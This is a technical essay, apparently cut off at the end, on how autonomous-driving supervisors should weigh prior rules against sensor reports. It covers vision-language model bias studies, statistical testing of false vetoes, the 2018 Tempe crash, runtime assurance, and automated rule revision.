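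A supervisor also has to deal with events that are merely rare, whereas four-legged parrots are impossible or nearly so. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,500 images of rare but real situations, using photographs where they could find them and generated images elsewhere. They first asked each model a question about the situation without the image, to get an answer based on prior knowledge alone. They then counted how often the model kept a wrong answer after seeing the image. GPT-5.5 did so 26% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30%.

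These figures are the closest in this research to a false-veto rate, although the test doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the evidence or detected it and overruled it. Ma and colleagues say that larger models do not reliably resist their priors better. But on average in their results, the largest model in each of the six open-model families kept its wrong expectation less often than the smallest.

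Newer models still have this problem. In *CounterCount*, Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9% on ordinary images and 47.5% on altered ones. Most of these tests ran with reasoning switched off, and companies have since released stronger models, so current error rates may be lower. *CueClash* (2026) found a related weakness, though it involves a visual shortcut rather than stored knowledge about the world. When models judged the positions of objects in three dimensions, GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by 35 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's by 25, depending on whether a cue in the flat picture pointed to the right answer.

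### Whether the models saw the evidence

A model can fail to report an anomaly because its perception is too weak or because it overrules what it perceives, and only the second problem calls for better arbitration. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases by showing models worked examples before asking a question. For instance, a model might see a five-legged dog with the answer "5" before being asked about a three-legged peacock. The examples show the model what the task is without retraining it.

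With 16 examples, the largest model tested improved by 27.2 points on images that contradicted its prior knowledge and by 2.9 points on ordinary images. This suggests that it could often already detect the answer in the image. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by sampling eight answers to each question instead of one, which raised the chance that at least one was right by 15 to 22 points. That is weaker evidence, because eight guesses are more likely than one to include the right answer even if the model detects nothing in the image.

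With worked examples, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals in the counting task but lost 6.3 points on ordinary ones. Making a system rely more on perception can therefore cause new errors where its prior knowledge was correct.

If a car uses a vision-language model as its detector, the model's learned prior could hide an anomaly before the supervisor receives any output. If the prior leads the model to report an empty motorway when there is an obstacle, the supervisor has no conflict to resolve. A prior written as a symbolic rule is easier to examine, because an engineer can read it, switch it off and compare the results.

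### When the image overrides correct knowledge

Models can also err in the other direction, by letting an image override prior knowledge. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, showed three smaller models images such as a blue strawberry. The models usually answered correctly when asked what colour "this" strawberry was, but often said blue when asked what colour "most" strawberries are. Accuracy on the general questions about colour and size was 84% to 97% with an ordinary image and 23% to 47% with an altered one.

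Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the cause in the attention heads of five models of a similar size. Attention heads move information between different parts of the input. Answers based on prior knowledge depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads. When the researchers disabled these heads, 68% to 96% of those answers switched to what the image showed, while only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers based on the image changed. These models followed the image by default and needed this small set of heads to answer from prior knowledge instead.

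This seems to contradict *CounterCount*, but the tasks differ. A strawberry's colour is visible across the whole object, whereas counting legs requires the model to examine particular parts. Lietzow and colleagues also analysed only cases in which the model could give both the visible colour and the usual one when asked. Their results therefore explain how a model switches between two answers it can already give, but don't establish that visual evidence generally overrides prior knowledge.

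A supervisor should be able to judge both whether a pedestrian is on the carriageway now and whether pedestrians are usually there. If it answers the first question solely from the rule that pedestrians are usually not on the carriageway, it will reject true reports. It also shouldn't abandon that useful rule because of one report, which may be an exception or false.

### Why ordinary test sets miss the problem

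When a rule holds for almost every case in a test set, a system can score well by following the rule and ignoring the evidence. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on *CounterCount*'s ordinary images, but did slightly worse than average on the altered ones. Adding a few anomalies to a large test set does little to reveal this problem. If 1 in 100 images were altered, the average model would score 91.2% instead of 91.6%.

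The effect is stronger on the motorway, where pedestrians are so rare that a supervisor that vetoes every report has a higher overall accuracy than one that accepts every report. In 10 million encounters, the first misses all 100 real pedestrians but makes no other mistakes, so it is 99.999% accurate. The second makes about 10,005 mistakes (10,000 false reports and 5 pedestrians the camera misses), so it is 99.9% accurate.

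The way engineers build a test set can remove all the anomalies from it. In the driving data that Giunchiglia and colleagues used, for example, every human-checked label obeyed the rules, so the data could never show a rule causing a false veto. Engineers who delete strange recordings as sensor errors may also be deleting real exceptions.

Even a test made of anomalies can be misleading, because a question that a model can answer without seeing the image doesn't test whether evidence can override a prior. Ma and colleagues found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the questions in earlier tests of this kind without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. In other cases, the wording of the question hinted at the answer, or the unusual answer already matched the model's prior.

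### A test with matched cases

An engineer can adapt the design of these experiments to test a supervisor. For each rule, the test should include cases that obey the rule and cases that break it but are otherwise as similar as possible. The test also needs false reports, because without them a supervisor that accepts every report would get a perfect score on the anomalies. For the motorway rule, the engineer could use a closed road and a realistic dummy that the sensors register as a person.

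| Case | Correct conclusion | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy in the left-hand lane | Somebody is on the carriageway | Whether the supervisor vetoes a true report |
| Same dummy on the hard shoulder | Nobody is on the carriageway | Whether it treats an ordinary case as an anomaly |
| High-visibility jacket on a cone in the left-hand lane | Nobody is on the carriageway | Whether it accepts a false report |

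The false-veto rate is the fraction of true anomaly reports that the supervisor vetoes. Suppose the dummy is in the lane in 400 trials and the camera reports it in 380. If the supervisor vetoes 57 of those reports, its false-veto rate is 57 ÷ 380, or 15%. The system misses the dummy in 77 of the 400 trials, or about 19%, with 20 misses caused by the camera and 57 by the supervisor's rule. An engineer who saw only the total might try to improve the camera when the rule was causing most of the misses.

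The engineer should report this rate next to the share of false reports that the supervisor accepts, since it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. If the supervisor sometimes suspends judgement, the engineer should count those cases separately.

An evaluation also has to weight the rates from a matched test by how often each case occurs on the road. In 10 million encounters, a supervisor with a 15% false-veto rate vetoes about 14 correct reports of pedestrians. If it also accepts 2% of the false reports, that adds about 200 mistakes, and the camera's 5 misses bring the total to about 219. A supervisor that vetoes everything misses all 100 pedestrians but makes no other mistakes, so it still has the higher overall accuracy, although the other supervisor recognises about 81 pedestrians.

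Some precautions from the vision-language experiments are worth copying. Wang and colleagues generated the ordinary and altered images with the same software, so that a model could not tell them apart by traces of editing. Two people then labelled each image without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both gave that answer. Ma and colleagues asked a question without an image, and the engineer can similarly check before each trial what the supervisor concludes without a report. If the supervisor doesn't conclude that the road is empty, the trial does not test whether a report can overcome the rule.

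Each important rule needs its own test result, because averages hide large differences. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number for 73% of the altered insects and similar creatures but for only 9% of the altered houses. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) let models compare an altered image with the original. GPT-5 was right 86% of the time on industrial images and 40% on medical ones.

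The anomalies should also include some that the engineer did not anticipate. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two models that scored 0% on animals with the wrong number of legs. Training on artificial drawings of animals raised this to between 22% and 35%, but the improvement did not carry over to other objects. Similarly, after an engineer adds an exception for breakdowns, the supervisor may handle stranded drivers very well but still veto reports of someone who has wandered onto the road. One solution is to have a person who has not seen the rules design some of the trials.

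### How many anomalies the test needs

A small test provides little information about the rate of a rare error. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the false-veto rate, calculated with a standard exact method.

| True reports of anomalies | False vetoes | Range for the false-veto rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% to 12% |
| 30 | 3 | 2% to 27% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% to 1.2% |
| 300 | 30 | 7% to 14% |
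| 3,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.12% |

A supervisor that makes no false vetoes in 30 reports might still reject more than one real pedestrian in ten. About 300 reports are enough to tell a false-veto rate near 10% from one near 1%. To show that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, the engineer needs several thousand reports with no false vetoes.

Comparisons between two systems need large samples too. Lietzow and colleagues repeated their experiment on a wider range of images but had only 21 suitable cases for one model. Disabling the heads changed 8 of the answers based on general knowledge and 3 of those based on the image. Even this difference was not statistically significant.

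The intervals also assume that the trials are independent. A hundred frames of one dummy in the same place count as little more than one trial, because whatever causes the first false veto will probably cause the rest. The engineer has to vary the weather, the lighting, the position of the dummy and the reason it is there.

Collecting these cases from ordinary driving would take far too long, because the camera would need about 32 million encounters to produce 300 true reports. Staged trials and simulations are much faster, but they estimate the false-veto rate only for the kinds of anomaly their designers thought to include. Real exceptions from the road are therefore especially valuable, but the supervisor can supply them only if it has kept the reports it vetoed.

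## Acting before the conflict is settled

A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second, so the supervisor often has to act before it can determine whether the camera or the motorway rule is wrong. The right action depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely the supervisor estimates it to be, so there can be good reason to brake even when it estimates that the road is probably empty.

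### How likely a pedestrian must be before braking pays

Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is there, *C* the cost of hitting them and *S* the cost of a needless emergency stop. If the car carries on, the expected cost is *p* × *C*. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *S*, assuming that braking always prevents the collision. Braking is cheaper when

*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*)

Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The threshold for braking is then 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01%. By the Bayesian calculation given earlier, a single camera report makes a pedestrian 0.9% likely. This is far above the threshold, so the car should brake even though the supervisor is 99% sure nobody is there.

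If a needless stop costs 100, the threshold rises to about 1% and the two options are nearly equal, with carrying on costing 94 on average and braking 99. Over the 10 million encounters counted earlier, braking for every camera report would avoid collisions costing 950,000 in total. The needless stops would cost about 10,000 in total at 1 each, or about 1,000,000 at 100 each.

These penalties are invented, and somebody has to choose the real ones. They also depend on the traffic, because a sudden stop on an empty road at night is much less dangerous than one in front of a lorry. The supervisor should therefore pass its probability to the part of the system that controls the car. If it passes on only its conclusion, "nobody there", the remaining 0.9% chance that somebody is there can't affect the decision, however little harm stopping would do.

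### What a second look is worth

The car can also wait for the second sensor and brake only if the combined evidence justifies it. The table gives the expected loss of each choice after the camera's report. These values hold if the sensors err independently and checking the second one takes no time.

| Cost of a needless stop | Carry on | Brake now | Look again, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
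| 20 | 94.1 | 19.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 10.4 |

When a needless stop counts as a loss of 100, the second look reduces the expected loss by about 84, because it prevents nearly all needless stops. Most of the remaining loss comes from pedestrians the second sensor misses. If the second sensor repeated half of the camera's false reports, the reduction would fall to about 35.

An observation is worth waiting for only if it could change the action. When a needless stop has a loss of 1, the second look can't change the decision to brake. Even if the second sensor detects nobody, the probability of a pedestrian is still about 0.1%, which is ten times the threshold for braking.

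Waiting also reduces the distance left for stopping. Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 20, so that the second look reduces the expected loss by about 10. If waiting leaves the car unable to stop in time for more than about 12% of the pedestrians the second sensor would confirm, the delay adds more loss than the look removes, and the car should brake immediately.

The car can reduce this loss by slowing down while it looks. From 70 mph, it needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²). If it first spends a second looking, it needs 101 metres if it holds full speed during that second, or 92 if it brakes gently, at 2 m/s². With a pedestrian 95 metres away, the car can still stop in time if it brakes gently while it looks, but not if it holds full speed.

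### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving system in a Volvo, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct a timeline of the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

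| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The label changed to "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 4.2 | The label changed back to vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The label alternated between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | The label changed to bicycle |
| 1.5 | The label changed to other, and the system planned to steer around the object |
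| 1.2 | The label changed to bicycle, directly in the car's path, and the system recognised an emergency but suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Some of the faults were wrong assumptions about the world. The software did not include crossing the road among the possible goals of a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from the movements of somebody it consistently labelled a pedestrian, but it never gave the woman that label. Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators to expect this.

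The software also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay still. Whenever the label changed, the software did not use the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore failed to predict that the object would enter the car's lane, although successive detections showed it moving sideways towards that lane. Although the label changed, it always implied that something was there.

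The system in Tempe never reported a pedestrian, so there was no such report for a rule to reject. The assumptions caused harm earlier, when the software predicted where the object would go.

The policy for acting under doubt was a separate fault. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the system held off for one second. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that, the system would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

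The wait took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact, which left too little time to act on anything the system learned during it. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, if the brakes had reached that deceleration instantly. Real brakes take time to respond, and Uber's limit on abrupt braking would have added to the delay. The system also had no cautious response to an object it could not identify. It could have started to slow down several seconds earlier, when the labels first disagreed.

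Uber added the delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, but the investigators do not say whether needless braking caused any of these crashes.

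The delay would also have been less dangerous with an attentive operator at the wheel. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. But the operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

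After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so this does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Because Uber had changed both the assumptions and the braking policy, the simulation can't show how much each contributed.

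### Run-time assurance

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

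Run-time assurance builds this kind of backup into the design. In its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor decides whether a complex main controller may act or a simple, verified one should take over. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two sorting programs, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that hasn't. A simple checker accepts the fast program's answer if it arrives in time and is sorted. Otherwise, the slow program does the sorting.

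A monitor often can't tell whether a steering or braking command is correct, but it can check whether the backup could still recover afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make recovery impossible and accept the others, even without confirming that they are correct.

The main controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

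The backup has to take over while it can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 mph has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. They therefore define the safe set as the states from which the system can keep satisfying its safety constraints indefinitely, which is smaller than the set of states that satisfy them now.

This gives the supervisor a deadline for its second look. If the camera reports a pedestrian 150 metres ahead and the car needs 70 metres to stop, the supervisor has 80 metres, or about two and a half seconds at 70 mph, to gather evidence. If it still can't rule out a pedestrian by then, the backup applies the brakes.

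A weaker backup has to intervene earlier. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 122 metres to stop, which leaves less than a second before it must start braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) describes this as a general limit of Simplex, because the main controller's freedom depends on how large a region engineers can certify for the backup. The paper's design constructs the region during operation to suit the conditions and switches between several backups.

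Engineers are also using Simplex with symbolic supervisors. In *GURU* (2026), a rules engine decides between learned agents and verified algorithms.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the architecture to perception. Its safety layer uses a geometric lidar method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. The method checks only whether an obstacle exists, so labels that keep changing, as they did in Tempe, would not affect it. An earlier version made an emergency stop whenever the learned system missed an obstacle that the safety layer flagged as critical. The new version brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

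The researchers tested both versions of the safety layer in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. When the learned system missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car hit it in every run without a safety layer and in no run with either version. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no car hit it, but the earlier version finished the route in only one run and the graded version in seven.

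The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. It would not cover somebody walking from one lane into another, as the woman in Tempe did. To use the graded response for pedestrians, an engineer would have to allow for how far a person could walk while the car approaches.

### When no action is safe under both readings

The classic form of Simplex assumes that the monitor knows the state of the world, which is exactly what is in doubt during a conflict. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve in this position. Take the action "keep the current speed", which is safe on an empty road and unsafe if a pedestrian is there. The limit is

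*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the probability that the monitor allows the action when a pedestrian is there, *β* is the probability that it refuses the action when nobody is there, and *δ* measures how well the observations separate the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

For one camera reading in the running example, *δ* is 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949. If the monitor brakes whenever the camera reports a pedestrian, *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.001, so *α* + *β* + *δ* is exactly 1. No other way of using that reading can reduce one error without increasing the other. If a reflection looks exactly like a person to every sensor, *δ* is 0, so a monitor that keeps the car's speed for 99% of such reflections will also keep it for at least 99% of real people who look the same.

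Wan and colleagues list three ways to stay safe without resolving the ambiguity. The engineer can prove in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, the system can choose an action that is safe in both states, or it can hand over to a certified fallback. On the motorway, the first option would make the pedestrian rule a hard one, and the monitor would repeat its false vetoes. The second is more promising because slowing gently or moving to an empty lane may be safe whether or not a pedestrian is there.

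Sometimes neither of the other options is available. Suppose a lorry is close behind, the other lanes are full and the reported pedestrian is too near for gentle braking to help. Hard braking may cause a crash, and carrying on may kill somebody. The supervisor can't guarantee safety, but it can still compare the expected harm of each action. If hard braking has a 2% chance of causing a crash as bad as hitting the pedestrian, its expected harm is 200 whether or not anyone is there. Braking is better only if the probability of a pedestrian is above 2%, which requires an independent second sensor to agree with the camera.

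The better remedy is to avoid that position. A car with a lorry close behind it can slow gradually, or let the lorry pass, before any report arrives.

Repeating a check until it passes also makes a wrong approval more likely. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If the planner keeps submitting new proposals until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance of an unsafe approval reaches 40% after ten attempts. The camera in the running example misses 5% of pedestrians. If its errors are also independent, and a car resumes its speed at the first frame in which the camera detects no one, the car has a 40% chance of doing so within ten frames while a pedestrian is in view throughout. The supervisor should combine all the frames instead of acting on a single one.

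### CoreSense

A monitor can do more than allow or refuse an action. *CoreSense* (Li, 2026) describes a robot system with a "belief gate" that returns one of four decisions: proceed, observe again, abstain or escalate. The gate checks whether each piece of evidence applies to the current task, is still current and conflicts with other evidence, and which source takes precedence. It returns "observe again" if evidence is old or incomplete, and "abstain" or "escalate" if a serious conflict remains.

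On two sets of test cases, the gate reduced the share of cases where the system wrongly proceeded from 20% and 40% to zero, without blocking any normal case. These results mainly show that the rules work as written. One set was constructed for the test, and the other used the labels from real robot recordings, with conflicts Li had inserted, so the gate did not have to detect anything in the images.

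The results were much worse when a vision-language model had to judge 40 of the recordings from video frames. The model was right about 55% of them, and the gate blocked all 40 episodes, 20 faulty and 20 normal. A version that could check a second camera view, and proceeded only when the model was at least 80% confident, blocked 12 normal episodes and allowed 6 faulty ones. These error rates, 60% and 30%, add up to 90%. They would add up to about 100% if the gate ignored the video and blocked episodes at random, so the video helped very little. After Li set the confidence threshold on separate recordings to keep wrong decisions to proceed below 5%, the gate again blocked everything.

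Measurements from a robot arm's motors and joints gave a better result. For one type of fault, the system never wrongly proceeded, but it blocked 36% of normal cases. For another, it wrongly proceeded in 17% of faulty cases and blocked 70% of normal ones.

None of the tests controlled a physical robot, and the same person designed the gate and the tests. The second camera view added a median of 2.2 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph would travel about 70 metres. Li did not measure what happens after the gate escalates, so the evaluation can't show whether a person would have resolved the conflict correctly or in time.

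### When to call a human

In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond usefully. Relying on constant human attention is also a problem. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails, so making the car more reliable could make its human backup worse at catching the failures that remain.

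Human help works better when the car can wait safely for an answer, but one event can make many cars ask at once. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, but that a spike in requests delayed the answers and added to congestion.

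Waymo says in *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it is giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross these junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but more cars will then act without a human check, so the information has to be reliable.

On the motorway, the supervisor should slow the car or stop it somewhere safe before asking for help. A remote worker is most useful if they know something the sensors can't detect, such as a police report of somebody on foot. If they have only the same camera image, they may recognise a reflection that fooled the detector, but they can't see behind a parked lorry.

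## Changing the rules or the detector after repeated conflicts

A single camera report of a pedestrian is weak evidence against the motorway rule. If such reports keep arriving, the detector or the rule probably needs to change. The detector may have started to make more mistakes, or the rule may have more exceptions than its author knew about. The supervisor can identify the pattern only if it stores the reports it vetoes.

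### What to keep from each veto

The supervisor should store the raw data, such as a few seconds of camera images and lidar readings, along with the label and confidence score, because nobody can check "pedestrian, 0.97" afterwards without it. A person can then look for a pedestrian in the data, and an engineer can run a newer detector on it, much as NASA's team reprocessed its satellite data. At one false report per 1,000 encounters, this takes little storage.

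Each entry also needs the time, the place, the software version, the rule that caused the veto, and the second sensor's output, even if that sensor detected nobody. The engineer also needs the total number of encounters, because 25 vetoes are surprising in 10,000 encounters but not in 25,000.

The log shouldn't list vetoed reports as detector errors, or no number of reports could ever count against the rule.

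### How many conflicts are too many

Suppose a car drives the same motorway every day and has 10,000 encounters there. Its camera falsely reports a pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 encounters. The engineer therefore expects about 10 vetoed reports from false detections and about 0.1 from real pedestrians, but the log contains 25.

If nothing has changed and the false reports are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens in many trials:

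*P*(exactly *k* reports) = *e*⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ ÷ *k*!

Summing this over every *k* from 25 upwards gives about 0.000047, or 1 in 21,000, so the engineer has good reason to think that something has changed.

The result depends heavily on the expected number of false reports. If the camera's normal rate were 1.5 per 1,000 encounters, the engineer should expect 15, and a count of 25 or more would occur about 1% of the time.

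Reports with a common cause also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 14 of the 25 reports came from one high-visibility jacket that hung on a cone for two weeks. The 25 reports then have only 12 separate causes. When the expected number is 10, 12 or more occur about 30% of the time.

An operator with many cars will also get some high counts by chance. If it tests 1,000 cars and investigates every count of 20 or more, it should expect three or four false alarms even if nothing is wrong. With a threshold of 25, it would expect one false alarm in about 21 rounds of testing.

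### Telling a faulty camera from a false rule

The count can't show what has changed. The camera may have degraded and now make 25 false reports per 10,000 encounters. Or it may work as well as before, but with people on the carriageway in about 16 of the 10,000 encounters. It would then detect 15 of them and make its usual 10 false reports.

Both explanations predict 25 reports, so the count doesn't change the odds between them. If the engineer thought beforehand that a degraded camera was ten times as likely as a motorway with regular pedestrians, that ratio still holds. Other checks can distinguish between the two explanations.

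| Check | If the camera has degraded | If people are on the carriageway |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor's output for the 25 reports | Agrees with about 0 | Agrees with about 14 |
| Other cars' cameras on this motorway | 10 reports per 10,000 encounters | 25 reports per 10,000 encounters |
| This car's camera on other motorways | 25 reports per 10,000 encounters | 10 reports per 10,000 encounters |
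| A person examines the stored images | Finds no pedestrians | Finds about 15 pedestrians |

The figures for the second sensor assume that its errors are independent of the camera's. If it repeats half of the camera's false reports, it will agree with 12 or 13 reports in the first case and 18 or 19 in the second, so the two cases will be much harder to tell apart.

Comparing cars and places can also mislead. A roadside poster of a person would cause false reports from every car on that motorway and none elsewhere, the same pattern that real pedestrians there would produce. Examining the images is the most direct check, and a person could label 25 sets in an afternoon. The engineer should mix in some images from other encounters so that the labeller doesn't know which reports the supervisor vetoed. The added images will also reveal some pedestrians the camera missed, who never appear in a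 log of vetoes.

### Four ways to repair a rule

If the images do show people on the carriageway, the engineer can change the rule in several ways:

- Narrow it with an exception, so that it no longer applies near a stopped vehicle.
- Weaken it, by turning a hard rule into a default or by raising the base rate of pedestrians on this motorway from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 630.
- Delete it, if it has become obsolete, like the rule that learner drivers do not use motorways.
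- Add a concept that the rule needs but the supervisor lacks. If people leave their cars in stationary traffic, the exception requires some way to recognise stationary traffic.

One repair may not be enough. Suppose 12 of the 15 reported pedestrians were near a stopped vehicle. An exception for stopped vehicles would cover those 12, but the other three would still be 30 times as many as the original base rate predicts. So the engineer should also weaken the rule.

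An exception can also fit the log too closely. If the engineer exempts the exact places where the 15 people stood, the new rule will cover every case in the log but probably fail on the next one. The engineer should therefore write the repair using only some of the stored cases and test it on the rest.

### Theory revision with NeTheR

Theory revision automates this work. It starts from an imperfect set of rules and looks for small changes that make the rules fit labelled examples better. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, but the classical systems could use only symbols that were already in the data.

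*Enabling Knowledge Refinement upon New Concepts in Abductive Learning* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds concepts in the data that are missing from the rules. It matches them to entries in a knowledge graph (a database of named things and their relationships) and revises the rules to resolve conflicts. The tests were small puzzles. The code's instructions, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, list comparing numbers that contain new digits, chess with new pieces, and multiples of three. On the road, the equivalent would be discovering that some objects are deer and then correcting the rule that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

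*Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeTheR, a system that can add a small neural network to a rule as a new condition. In one example, an expert's rule for selecting photographs of birds and fish requires the animal to have hollow bones or gills, which excludes penguins. NeTheR can add a third alternative to the rule, a neural network that takes the photograph as input and might learn to recognise wings.

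NeTheR can remove a condition, add one based on existing symbols, or add a neural one. To decide what a new condition should do, it temporarily sets part of the rule to true or false and records which examples change classification. Changing that part can affect only those examples, so NeTheR learns the new condition from them. For the motorway rule, these would be the reports the rule rejects, and the new condition would have to identify the ones it rejects wrongly.

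Training a network for every possible position would take too long. NeTheR instead calculates the F1 score that the revised rule would have if the new network were always right on the affected examples (*B*) and if it were always wrong (*W*). The expected score is

*αB* + (1 − *α*)*W*

where *α* is an estimate of how close new networks usually come to the best case. NeTheR subtracts the best score it can get without a new network and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures the risk. It adapts this calculation from the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare returns with risk.

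In a worked example, *B* is 0.86, *W* is 0.50 and the best change without a network scores 0.77. If *α* is 0.5, training a network has an expected score of 0.68, so NeTheR makes the change without one. If earlier networks have done well and *α* is 0.8, the expected score is 0.79, so NeTheR trains a network.

To test NeTheR, Bocklandt and colleagues generated 216 correct rules for nine datasets and damaged them by removing conditions. The damaged rules had average F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.80 across the datasets, and NeTheR raised these by 0.07 to 0.15. In a second test, NeTheR started from decision trees learned from data. It improved the scores on all six image datasets, by 0.05 to 0.16, but reduced them on the three music and time-series datasets, by 0.03 to 0.10.

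Across both tests, the new neural conditions added an average of 0.01 to the F1 score, compared with 0.02 for new symbolic conditions and 0.03 for removals. On the music and time-series data, they raised the score by 0.14 on the examples NeTheR used to choose changes but lowered it by 0.07 on new examples.

### What the reviewer objected to

The first version of *Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention* (2026) claimed consistent, statistically significant improvements in every setting. Gustav Šír, who reviewed it for the journal, pointed out that the results on music and time series contradicted this. He also objected that the hidden correct rules had the same structure as the rules NeTheR searches through, that the competing methods were weak, and that earlier systems had already revised symbolic knowledge with neural networks.

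Bocklandt and colleagues narrowed their claims, changed the title and added the breakdown of how much each kind of change contributed. They defend the first test as a controlled check of whether NeTheR can find small repairs. Šír accepted the new version and concluded that the symbolic changes account for most of the improvement and that the neural concepts are a fragile addition. Šír suspected that NeTheR had overfitted, partly because it tested so many candidate changes on the same examples.

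The first test also gave NeTheR help that an engineer would not have. It capped the number of changes at the number of conditions the researchers had removed, but nobody knows in advance how many mistakes a real rule contains.

For a supervisor, the need for correct labels is a bigger obstacle. If the log records every vetoed report as "nobody there", NeTheR will detect no errors in the motorway rule. Even with correct labels, a system that maximises an average score gains little from fixing a rare exception. A neural condition would also be hard for an engineer to inspect, because NeTheR gives it no predefined meaning, so the rule would say "unless network 1 is active" rather than "unless a vehicle has stopped".

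### ALIGNED

NeTheR treats its labels as correct and allows that the rules may be wrong. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* describes ALIGNED, a 2025 system that allows for errors in both. When an experimenter switches off or boosts one gene, ALIGNED predicts whether the activity of each of thousands of genes will go up, go down or show no significant change.

The system has a knowledge base of which genes activate or inhibit which others, and a neural network trained on experiments. It follows chains of these gene relationships. For example, if gene A activates B and B inhibits C, boosting A should reduce C's activity.

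When the researchers compared several such knowledge bases with experimental data, 42% to 71% of the relationships derived from the data were missing from the knowledge bases, and at least 14% directly contradicted them. Neither source deserves automatic priority, because experiments are noisy, and the knowledge bases are partly out of date and cover well-studied genes better than others.

A component called the adaptor chooses a source for each gene separately. It outputs 0 to use the network's prediction or 1 to use the knowledge base's. Training balances three penalties:

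- The first counts the genes for which the combined prediction differs from the knowledge base, which favours the knowledge base.
- The second applies if the adaptor uses the knowledge base for more than a set number of genes.
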